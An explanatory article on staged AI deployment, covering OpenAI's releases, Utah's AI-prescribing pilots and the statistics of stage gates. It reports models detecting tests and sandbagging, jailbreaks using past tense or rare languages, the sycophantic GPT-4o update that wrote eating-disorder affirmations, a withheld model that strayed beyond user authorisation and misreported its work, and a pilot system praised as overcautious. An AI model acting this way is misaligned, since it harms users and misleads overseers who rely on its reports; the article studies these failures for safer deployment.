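# Learning where a general-purpose AI model is safe by deploying it in stages

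## Why developers learn about a model's safety from its use

Staged deployment means releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) system in steps. Each step brings wider access, more permitted uses or less supervision, and depends on what the developer learned from the one before. The practice matters most for AI models that have no single purpose. One language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can answer a pupil's homework questions on a website. A manufacturer can put the same model into a talking doll that chats with older people who live alone, like the dolls that local governments in South Korea give out. An engineer can connect it to a wheelchair and use its output as commands to the chair.

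A developer learns little from a model's safe handling of homework about whether it is safe in a doll that talks with a widow or in a wheelchair that moves on its commands. A pupil who gets a wrong date can look it up, and a teacher will probably catch it. The widow may mention in passing that she has stopped taking her tablets, and nobody else hears the doll's reply. The wheelchair moves before anyone has read the command. Even with the same model, the users, the subjects and the chance of catching an error change from one product to the next.

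A *general-purpose model* is a trained AI model that people can use for many different tasks and build into many products. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, contrasts such models with narrow AI, which does one job, such as playing chess. An *application* is a product or service built on a model, so the website, the doll and the wheelchair are three applications. An *incident* is a single event in which a system in use caused harm or could have. A *failure mode* is a recognisable way a system goes wrong, and one failure mode can cause many incidents. Suppose the doll agrees that the widow may skip her tablets, and the wheelchair obeys when its user tells it to ignore a kerb. Those two incidents may share a failure mode, a tendency to go along with whatever the user proposes. The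 report warns that a fault in a widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it, which is another reason to study each incident closely.

A *safe domain* is the set of uses, users and conditions for which someone has shown that a system's rate of harmful failure is acceptably low. Makers of automated vehicles use a related term, *operational design domain*, for the conditions a vehicle is designed to handle, such as roads, places, speeds, weather and time of day. Some cars can detect that conditions have changed and respond, for example by switching off automatic lane changes in heavy traffic. The maker specifies an operational design domain in advance as a statement of intent, whereas a safe domain is a finding and may turn out smaller than the maker intended.

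Conversation is also harder to restrict than driving. A carmaker can limit a feature to motorways in daylight, but a doll's maker who forbids the doll to give medical advice still cannot stop the widow from bringing up her medication. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings like this, which have too many possible situations for a developer to foresee and test.

### Access, uses and supervision

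A developer can stage three things: who has access to a system, which uses it permits, and how much the system does without supervision.

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released its image generator DALL·E 2 in stages. According to *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company began with 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, then admitted 1,000 people a week, then opened it to more than a million, and finally dropped the waiting list. Early users are seldom typical, though, and artists will ask for different pictures than the wider public does. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of general-purpose models, notes that a staged release may not reveal every use. It proposes that a neutral third party choose who gets early access. This would also protect outside auditors, who might otherwise soften their findings for fear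 that the developer would shut them out.

Staging by use means that the developer allows some tasks but not others. OpenAI did this with its first commercial language models. For instance, it let a few customers generate long texts to learn under what conditions it could safely allow this, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022).

Developers can also loosen supervision in steps. At first, a person may approve every action before the system carries it out (a "human in the loop"). Later, the person may only watch, or check a sample of its actions afterwards. The developer can also withhold internet access or permission to change files. Bengio and colleagues see heightened risk in AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight, because people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

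These dimensions can vary independently. A homework site may have millions of users but no power to act on anything, while a driverless taxi acts on its own but may carry only a few hundred passengers. A developer who widens two dimensions at once and then sees more failures will have trouble telling which change caused them.

### Why tests before release fall short

Before release, developers test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, and recruit red teams, people who try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to probe its language model GPT-4, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI acknowledged that the way it chose them favoured risks that academics and AI firms were already concerned about.

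Even a large test covers few situations. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations will miss that failure about 99 times in 100, but a service that handles a million conversations a day will produce it about ten times daily. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than one in 100,000, a developer would need to see roughly 300,000 conversations without a failure (the rule of thumb is three divided by the rate). That calculation holds only if the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones.

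Safety tests rarely match the way people use a model. Small changes in wording matter. Researchers cited by Bengio and colleagues got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense, and others did so by writing in languages that were rare in the training data. Many benchmarks also use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by using a shortcut. In 2022, OpenAI complained that some academic tests measured one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, while others lumped everything together as "toxicity", and that the prompts were often unlike what a customer would write.

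Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, confirming users' false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A doll manufacturer who made a model friendlier for lonely customers could therefore make it more dangerous without the usual tests revealing it. A second study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models that had done well on benchmarks.

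Models can also often tell a test from real use. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now do this more commonly, and in some experiments they performed below their ability during an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, and adding more questions of the same kind will not help.

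Observing real use avoids much of this, but users meet the failures first, and people like the widow have not agreed to take part in an experiment. Repairs are also awkward once other businesses depend on a model. Bengio and colleagues note that fixes after release disrupt operations and that current post-release measures have limited effect. Releasing a model in small steps exposes fewer people to a failure that the developer has not yet found, though a small group of users will also take longer to run into a rare one.

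### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Staged release of language models began with OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. The company worried that people would use the model maliciously, for example to spread disinformation, so it released four sizes over nine months, smallest first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI found little misuse. But anyone could download the released versions, so OpenAI could not take one back.

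OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers. From June 2020, outside developers could use it only through an API, which let their software send text to the model and receive a reply. At the launch, OpenAI argued that this was safer because it could widen access over time and adjust access if an application proved harmful. Every application had to pass a review before it went live. Reviewers considered whether OpenAI currently supported that kind of use, and how open-ended and risky the application was. An earlier version of OpenAI's application form said the company would typically respond within two business days by approving the application, asking for more information or, in some cases, refusing it.

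In November 2021 OpenAI removed the waiting list, saying that progress on safeguards had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021) reported that the company could still review applications before launch and monitor them for misuse.

OpenAI learned from those two years partly that it had guarded against the wrong things. It had built its rules and detection systems around misuse that its researchers expected, such as misleading political content and malicious software. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's output early on, because it expected propagandists to want long articles. In the pilot with long texts, it found that such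 caps had little effect on rule-breaking, and it came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading material were the greater danger.

That is good evidence that developers can correct their guesses by seeing how people use a model. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI had the misuse under control, because the count includes only the people it caught and the company gave no rates. In the same post, OpenAI asked what kinds of incident it might still be missing.

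By March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, learning from use had become a declared purpose of release. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists "learning from deployment" among the aims OpenAI was balancing, along with limiting risk and enabling good uses. OpenAI used data from earlier models, including ChatGPT, to train GPT-4 to invent fewer facts, and it built a test from real answers flagged as untrue. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at keeping to a text it had been given. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from what OpenAI learned from earlier models, because GPT-4 was also more capable.

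### The practice in 2026

OpenAI now calls this approach iterative deployment. Its undated statement *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of AI progress. If AI were to leap suddenly from toy problems to world-changing power, experience with today's systems would teach little about the dangerous one, and extreme caution would make sense. OpenAI says it held that view when it withheld GPT-2. If progress is instead continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The case for staged deployment rests heavily on this second view. Even so, OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones, and it expects that it may have to confine some future systems to trusted users or constrained settings.

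Other developers use the same tools. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed staged release to limited groups, access through controlled online services, and licences or use policies that forbid certain applications. Companies also vet some users and frequently close accounts they find being used for crime. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they will manage risks as their models grow more capable. Most such measures were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them law. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, give up much of this control because they cannot recall the model and others can remove its safeguards.

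### Two standards for calling a domain safe

A developer who has watched a system in use still has to decide what counts as safe enough. One option is for the developer or a regulator to set a maximum failure rate, say one dangerous reply in 100,000 conversations, and call the domain safe if the evidence indicates that the system stays below it. Established safety-critical industries often use numerical thresholds like this. For general-purpose models, Bengio and colleagues find that nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. A maximum rate also requires a definition of failure and a unit of use. The rate per conversation will be much lower than the rate per user if each user talks to the doll every night for a year.

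Under the other standard, a system is safe enough if it does less harm than the human or product it replaces would do in the same conditions. If a night nurse misses one emergency in 500 and a monitoring system misses one in 1,000, the system meets this standard but still fails a ceiling of one in 10,000. The average can also hide a change in which patients are harmed, because the system may miss emergencies that the nurse would have caught.

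The talking doll may look poor compared with a visiting carer but good compared with an empty flat, which is the realistic alternative for many widows. Some AI companies already make a different comparison. They assess a new model's marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the risk it adds beyond that of existing models or other technologies. This leaves out the person whose work the system takes over. It also allows total risk to grow, since each new model can pass by being only slightly riskier than the last.

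Either standard can support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. For now developers mostly choose the standard and judge the result themselves. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable.

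## Setting the limits of each stage and deciding when to widen them

Before each stage, the developer has to decide what the system may do and what evidence would justify going further. The evidence or decision required to move to the next stage is called a *stage gate*. Companies often keep these details private, but Utah publishes the agreements it signs with companies that test AI products there, so outsiders can follow the process closely.

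On 5 October 2026 one of those companies, Nolla Health, began offering an app that assesses acne and prescribes treatment. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the app starts at $4.99 a month. The patient photographs their face and answers questions about their medical history. The software scores the acne, chooses a medicine and sends a prescription to a pharmacy. Ordinarily a doctor or another licensed prescriber must write the prescription. Utah has lifted that requirement for Nolla for one year through its regulatory sandbox, a programme that relaxes a rule for a single company so that the state can learn whether the rule should change.

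Physicians will check the acne prescriptions written by Nolla's AI app in three stages, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). For the first 100 patients, they approve every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions without waiting for approval, and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. The app does only one job, so its limits are easier to write than a chatbot's, but a chatbot developer goes through the same steps.

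### Choosing the first use

A good first use has low stakes, reversible errors, and a person who can check the result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy similarly explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it is less willing to test a product the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm would be to reverse. The office began with prescription refills because they are a narrow task with a safety question that is easy to state.

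Writing a new prescription is a bigger step than renewing an old one, so the choice of condition matters more. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, says the company started with acne because creams and gels treat it well. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient whose skin reacts badly can stop using the cream. Patients also check in weekly, so the company has a chance to notice when a treatment isn't working. A doctor can independently assess each case using the same photographs and answers as the AI.

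Some of the mistakes the app could make would do more harm than the creams themselves. If it mistakes another skin condition for acne, the patient may lose weeks before seeing a doctor. Starting with a low-risk use also reveals little about riskier ones. Nolla hopes eventually to treat patients as young as 13 and is looking into prescribing birth control. Utah would learn almost nothing from the treatment of 500 adults with acne about whether the software can safely choose a contraceptive.

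### Writing down the limits and enforcing them

Nolla's agreement combines several kinds of limit. The AI may be used only for mild to moderate acne, and it can prescribe only from a fixed list of eight topical medicines. Customers must be Utah adults who are not pregnant or breastfeeding and have no organ impairment. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* also lists a weakened immune system as an exclusion. In the first stage, two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve each prescription.

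A fixed list of treatments limits the harm to patients even if nobody knows how the software will fail, because it can still prescribe only one of eight creams. Makers of home robots use the same idea when they block particular functions. A limit on uses or customers works only if the system can detect cases outside the limit, and human approval works only while the human pays attention. A fixed list is therefore the most dependable of these limits, but it suits few general-purpose products because a developer cannot list every acceptable sentence.

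A written limit also has to be enforced, and Utah wants this done by fixed rules in the software, so that the same facts always produce the same refusal. Nolla's system must stop or call in a human if, for instance, a patient's acne scores above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, a severity scale. The state calls these automatic refusals "hard stops", and riskier drugs need more of them. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a separate pilot by August AI, whose refill system must screen for drug interactions and suicidality.

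Even a perfectly reliable rule depends on its inputs. The AI scores severity from the photographs, so if it mistakes severe acne for moderate acne, the hard stop won't trigger. The pregnancy rule also depends on what the patient discloses. A physician who reads only the AI's summary will miss a wrong score or an undisclosed pregnancy, but checking the photographs might reveal the wrong score.

Financial incentives can also undermine a limit. A company that pays doctors to handle difficult cases saves money when its software refers fewer of them. Utah's office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients, and that companies must treat a referral as the system working correctly. Companies must also file monthly reports, and the state audits them while the agreement is in force.

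### How much a clean stage proves

Suppose the physicians examine the prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients and find no harmful failure, meaning a prescription that would injure the patient or leave a serious condition untreated. Let *p* be the true rate of such failures. One prescription is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so if the cases are independent, *n* in a row are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

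A high failure rate would make a long clean run unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean cases the upper bound is 3%, and after 500 it is 0.6%.

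The bound is the highest rate that is still plausible given the evidence, and the true rate may be far lower. But at a rate of 3%, the next 400 patients would receive 12 harmful prescriptions, and in that stage the prescriptions reach the pharmacy before a doctor has seen them. A flawless first stage cannot rule that out. Utah may reasonably accept this risk for acne cream, but accepting it for a heart drug would be reckless.

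The evidence is still useful after one failure in *n* cases, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 4.7% for 100 cases. Whoever decides when to move to the next stage should settle beforehand whether one failure rules it out, because they may be tempted to explain the failure away once it has happened.

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, they find failures at a rate of *p*/2. A run with no detected failures then shows only that *p*/2 is below 3/*n*, so the bound on *p* doubles to 6/*n*. That is 6% after 100 patients and 1.2% after 500. Utah's second reviewer helps if the two physicians miss failures independently. If each catches half, together they catch three quarters, and the bound after 100 patients falls to 4%. But doctors who look at the same blurred photograph will often make the same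 mistake, and then the second opinion adds little.

A developer can also calculate how likely a stage is to reveal an existing failure. If the failure occurs independently with probability *p* in each case, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* cases is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 100 cases | In 500 cases | In 500 cases if reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
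| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 2% |

Nolla's first two stages would very probably expose a common fault, but they would probably miss one that harms one patient in 1,000 and almost certainly miss one that harms one in 10,000. The third stage would reveal faults even more slowly, because physicians may review as few as a tenth of the prescriptions. If one prescription in 1,000 is harmful, about ten patients on average will have received a harmful prescription for every one that appears in the monthly sample. Complaints and reports of side effects may reveal the problem sooner, but only if the patient realises that something is wrong.

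By this arithmetic, showing that a disaster is rare can take years of testing. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied it to automated cars. Human drivers in the United States were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A fleet of 1,000 would need 15 months.

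A developer whose system's worst failure is rare and grave therefore cannot wait for a clean record to prove the system safe. It can count more frequent events, such as minor crashes or near misses, if it has reason to think that their rate rises and falls with the rate of deaths. Or it can limit the system so that the worst failure cannot happen, as Nolla's list does by leaving out every pill.

### When the cases are not alike

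The rule of three assumes that 100 uses are 100 independent trials of one fixed system on people like those it will serve later. Real deployments break all of these assumptions to some extent.

Cases may not be independent. Press accounts differ on whether Nolla's first stage covers 100 patients or 100 prescriptions, and the difference matters. If one patient renews the same cream four times, the last three renewals add little new information. Failures also cluster. Suppose the software misreads acne on very dark skin, and only five of the first 100 patients have very dark skin. A clean result for those five leaves an upper bound of 45% for people like them, however good the overall figure looks. (The exact formula is needed here, since 3/*n* is accurate only when *n* is fairly large.)

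Utah ran into this problem with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs, with physicians reviewing renewals live for the first 250 patients and afterward for the next 1,000. Under the original agreement, the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. That is an average of barely more than one per drug, and popular drugs could have accounted for most of them. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. This is a much better rule, because a good record with one group no longer helps another group advance.

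Software also changes. If Nolla updates its model after patient 80, the remaining 20 clean cases are the only direct evidence about the new version, and the upper bound from those cases alone is about 14%. Restarting the count after every small correction would penalize a company for making repairs, but if the count never restarted, the company could earn approval with one system and operate another. The gate's rules should therefore specify in advance which changes restart the count.

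Retries also weaken a gate. A system that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 cases without a failure. If it gets five attempts, and the repairs between them do not work, the chance that it passes at least once rises to about 22%. The record should therefore include the number of attempts as well as the successful one.

The users may change as well. The first people to pay for an AI acne app are probably comfortable with phones and careful with questionnaires. Later patients may take worse photographs or skip questions. If the developer opened the app to 13-year-olds, it would need new evidence for that group, both because the patients would be younger and because a parent might fill in the form.

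### Gates that count agreement

Harmful failures are too rare to be a useful measure early on, so Utah's gates are mostly based on how often the AI and the physicians agree. For pilots like Nolla's, the state requires at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops before the company can apply to leave the first stage. The Utah Department of Commerce set a stricter standard for a pilot that renews mental-health prescriptions, requiring above 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000.

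Nolla should clear its gate. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the system agreed with doctors more than 96% of the time in the company's internal tests. But with only 100 cases, chance can easily change the result. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% will fall short of 95 out of 100 about one time in five, and one that agrees only 90% of the time will pass by luck about one time in 17. Those odds are tolerable if the next stage is cautious and a company that fails can try again a few times, but 100 cases are too few to distinguish finely between a good system and a mediocre one.

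A high agreement rate also doesn't guarantee safety. A 95% threshold allows five disagreements in 100, which could be minor differences over equally good creams or serious errors. Utah did ask about the reasons for the disagreements in the Doctronic pilot. The state's AI office said in a status report on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that the company had rated every reported disagreement between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Those ratings come from the company's own analysis, but the state has since begun an independent check.

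Because doctors sometimes disagree, the AI's rate of agreement with them should be compared with how often two doctors agree with each other, rather than with 100%. According to slides from the State of Utah, Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the AI about that often. This is encouraging, although two doctors and an AI can all overlook the same thing. The American College of Physicians argued in a letter to the licensing board that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. It pointed out that a doctor handling a refill request sometimes notices that the patient is getting worse. If the reviewing doctor sees only the request, neither the doctor nor the AI will notice the decline, and the prescription will count as an agreement.

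Agreement is also stronger evidence if the physician decides before seeing the AI's answer. Someone who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row will be inclined to approve the next. The state could test for this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the ones under review and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could then use the measured rate instead of guessing that they catch half.

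### Widening, holding and withdrawing

Utah's AI office says that pilots advance when the evidence supports it, not on a set schedule, and that a missed benchmark stops them from advancing. August AI and Expect Fitness, which launched pilots alongside Nolla's, need written approval before they can reduce human oversight.

Doctronic is an example of a hold. About three months after launch, it was still in its first phase, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident, but the state said it was too early for firm conclusions. Outside testers had also found ways that someone might deliberately exploit the system. Ordinary use would be unlikely to reveal these weaknesses, because ordinary patients do not try to exploit the system.

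Withdrawal can be partial. Utah removed two drugs from Doctronic's list but let the rest of the pilot continue. The drugs were flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache medicines. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, similarly took its cars off freeways. A severe adverse event would lead to a broader withdrawal for Nolla. The company would have to tell the state within 24 hours, the AI would stop issuing prescriptions on its own, and physicians would go back to reviewing all of them.

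Widening a stage is safer if it can be reversed, but that requires enough doctors to resume full review. A company that has grown to 20,000 patients on monthly spot checks may not have enough doctors to approve every prescription at short notice. It might then have to turn patients away, which would put pressure on everyone to judge the event that prompted the reversal as less severe. Before widening a stage, the state could ask the company to show that it can staff a return to full review.

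It also matters who approves each stage. In a letter of April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which licenses the state's doctors, complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact. Cabrera (2026) reported in *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* that the board wanted the pilot to stop immediately. The state continued the pilot, but the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) promised the board a larger part in vetting and oversight. The board's protest improved the next pilot, Nolla's. Nolla met the board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions.

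Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects to reducing human review in stages and warns that such designs make review occasional rather than continuous. This accurately describes Nolla's third stage, in which up to nine in ten prescriptions may go out without a doctor ever looking at them. Defenders can answer that the company would have no reason to build the system if a doctor had to check every prescription forever. That is a reason to want to reach the third stage, but the state still needs evidence that doing so is safe.

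### Gates at AI companies

Companies that build general-purpose models mostly decide for themselves when a model can move to the next stage. OpenAI set out its procedure for the most serious risks in an April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework*. Staff first report on whether a new model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has reached the level OpenAI calls High, the company will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A second report covers those safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads both reports, judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation. Company leaders can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

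For years the most important review was the one before public release, but a company's staff can use a powerful model long before customers do. In November 2026 OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also extends its risk assessments to some internal uses, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

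Staff make useful early users because they know the model may misbehave and can report problems to the people who built it. But they are an unusual group doing unusual work, so a month of engineers using the model without trouble is little evidence of how it would treat a frightened teenager.

OpenAI added a limit on customers when it launched GPT-5.6, a family of three models, in 2026. It started with a group of organisations, reportedly about 20. Lauren McHugh Olende, who works on open AI at IBM, pointed out on IBM's podcast that the group was small and largely undisclosed. Twenty organisations can produce an enormous number of conversations, but the rule of three does not turn that number into a very tight bound on the failure rate, because conversations from the same workplace are shaped by the same habits and rules and so are not independent. Without knowing who the organisations were,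 outsiders cannot judge which failures the first stage could reveal.

On the same podcast, the IBM engineer Chris Hay argued instead for releasing everything, letting everyone discover the real problems, and then fixing them. This would find faults faster, but it would also expose everyone to them at once, and the fixes would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

OpenAI also decided in 2026 not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what work it had done. Jain describes a trade-off in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI wants its models to respect limits, but also to keep going when a task gets difficult instead of giving up out of "laziness". GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier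 models at persisting.

Utah could simply prefer caution, and its slides describe Doctronic's system as generally overcautious and present that as good. A company selling an assistant will lose customers if the assistant keeps stopping to ask permission. That makes OpenAI's refusal to release the model more impressive, since the model was better in a way customers would have noticed. The refusal also shows that OpenAI's review can block a release, which a string of approvals could not have shown. But Jain named the qualities that fell short without saying what score would have been good enough. Nolla's threshold is public, so anyone can see whether the company met it and object if the state lowers it, which outsiders cannot do with OpenAI's.

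### Where experts see weaknesses in staging

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from general-purpose models, including staged deployment. Several experts liked staged deployment because it reveals real effects on a small scale and gives developers time to adapt, and they noted that other industries also use it.

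Staging is not among the survey's eight priority measures, though. Incident reporting, outside audits before release and risk assessments before release ranked highest. That ranking deserves only moderate weight, because three quarters of the experts invited did not complete the survey and fewer than 8% of those who did worked in industry. Participants also had to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator supervised it, which is rarely true of staged release today.

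The experts' written objections are more informative than the ranking. Some said that certain harms appear only at a large scale or among more varied users. For example, an app that slightly overuses antibiotics such as clindamycin to treat acne could encourage resistant bacteria if a million people use it, and no review of individual prescriptions would reveal that. A developer would need to monitor total antibiotic use as well as individual cases.

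Others observed that people with bad intentions can wait for a later stage. Someone who plans to use a model for fraud has no reason to try it while the company is watching 20 customers closely. A first stage without incidents is therefore much better evidence about accidents than about misuse. The outside testers who probed Doctronic partly addressed this problem by attacking the system themselves, without waiting for a real attacker.

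Experts also pointed out that staging does little for models whose weights anyone can download. The survey's version of the measure would require developers to offer a model through a controlled online service before publishing its weights. That can expose some faults beforehand, but publication is still a single, irreversible step, so it requires stronger evidence than a step the company can reverse.

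The last worry was false reassurance. If a stage misses a major risk, its clean record may make everyone less careful than if there had been no stage at all. The table above suggests this could easily happen, because 500 patients would usually be too few to expose a one-in-a-thousand danger, even though 500 without trouble feels like a lot. Reporting the upper bound next to the clean record would help, since officials would probably hesitate longer over "up to six failures per 1,000 cases" than over "no failures in 500 cases", although both describe the same evidence.

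### Early users as test subjects

Staging has a moral drawback, because the first people to use the model help reveal its failures. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the Doctronic pilot an experiment and urges caution. Drug trial participants give informed consent, and an ethics committee reviews the plan beforehand. Utah's published vetting steps involve clinicians and licensing boards but mention no ethics committee.

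Supporters can reply that every new product has first users, and that releasing it to everyone at once would make everyone a test subject, with less supervision. Nolla's patients choose to sign up, and Utah law requires disclosure when someone deals with AI in a regulated occupation. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a human doctor at any hour, and they keep their right to sue. Nolla must have insurance or funds to cover harm caused by the AI. Without the pilot, some people with acne would go untreated because a dermatologist's visit typically costs $150 to $300.

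That reply is fairly strong for Nolla, because its patients are adults and the likely injuries are small. It is weaker for people who sign up because they cannot afford any treatment other than a $5 app, since they have little real choice. It does not cover bystanders, such as a pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless taxi, because they never consented. For them, deployment has to be justified by low risk, close supervision and a developer who will stop quickly.

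The first hundred patients also don't bear most of the risk, because two doctors check every prescription before those patients receive it, which may be more attention than they would get in an ordinary clinic. The next 400 have more reason to worry, because a mistake can reach them up to a week before anyone reviews it. In the third stage most patients will get no review at all, and by then they may reasonably believe that the testing is over. Utah could partly answer the objection by telling each patient which stage they are in and whether a doctor will check their prescription before they use it.

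## What chatbots have revealed

People can bring any subject to a chatbot, whereas Nolla's app asks every patient about acne. They use ChatGPT for homework and code, and for advice about their health, their marriages and whether to go on living. Chatbots were also the first products built on general-purpose models to reach hundreds of millions of people, so they provide the fullest record of what mass use reveals.

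### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, to users, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This failure mode is usually called *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a single-minded pursuit of human approval. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT wrote them.

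OpenAI watched the early feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it knew the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

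In that first account, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison had found it thin, but he compared the second, published on 2 May, to a good engineering report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). In it, OpenAI explains that it trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

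Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings are 0.5 for the candid reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the thumbs ratings have 20% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they have 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply wins whenever the thumbs ratings have more than a third of the weight, even if the ratings themselves stay the same.

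OpenAI staged this release, first trying the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. Those users seemed to like the new version, and the automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the favourable test results and launched the update, a decision it called wrong a week later.

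The trial misled OpenAI because approval is a poor sign of benefit. A user who is told that it would be brave to quit their job tonight may press thumbs-up right away, but that rating won't reflect the consequences, which arrive weeks later. A larger trial would not have helped. If 60% of users prefer a flattering version, a trial ten times the size will measure that preference more precisely and make the case for release look stronger. The public complaints after launch were more informative than the trial because people could describe what had gone wrong and show each other the worst examples.

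OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests. It promised to block launches over personality, deception or unreliability even when its metrics looked good, and to give its testers' impressions more weight. It also planned an optional early phase in which volunteers would comment directly on a new model, giving more detail than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

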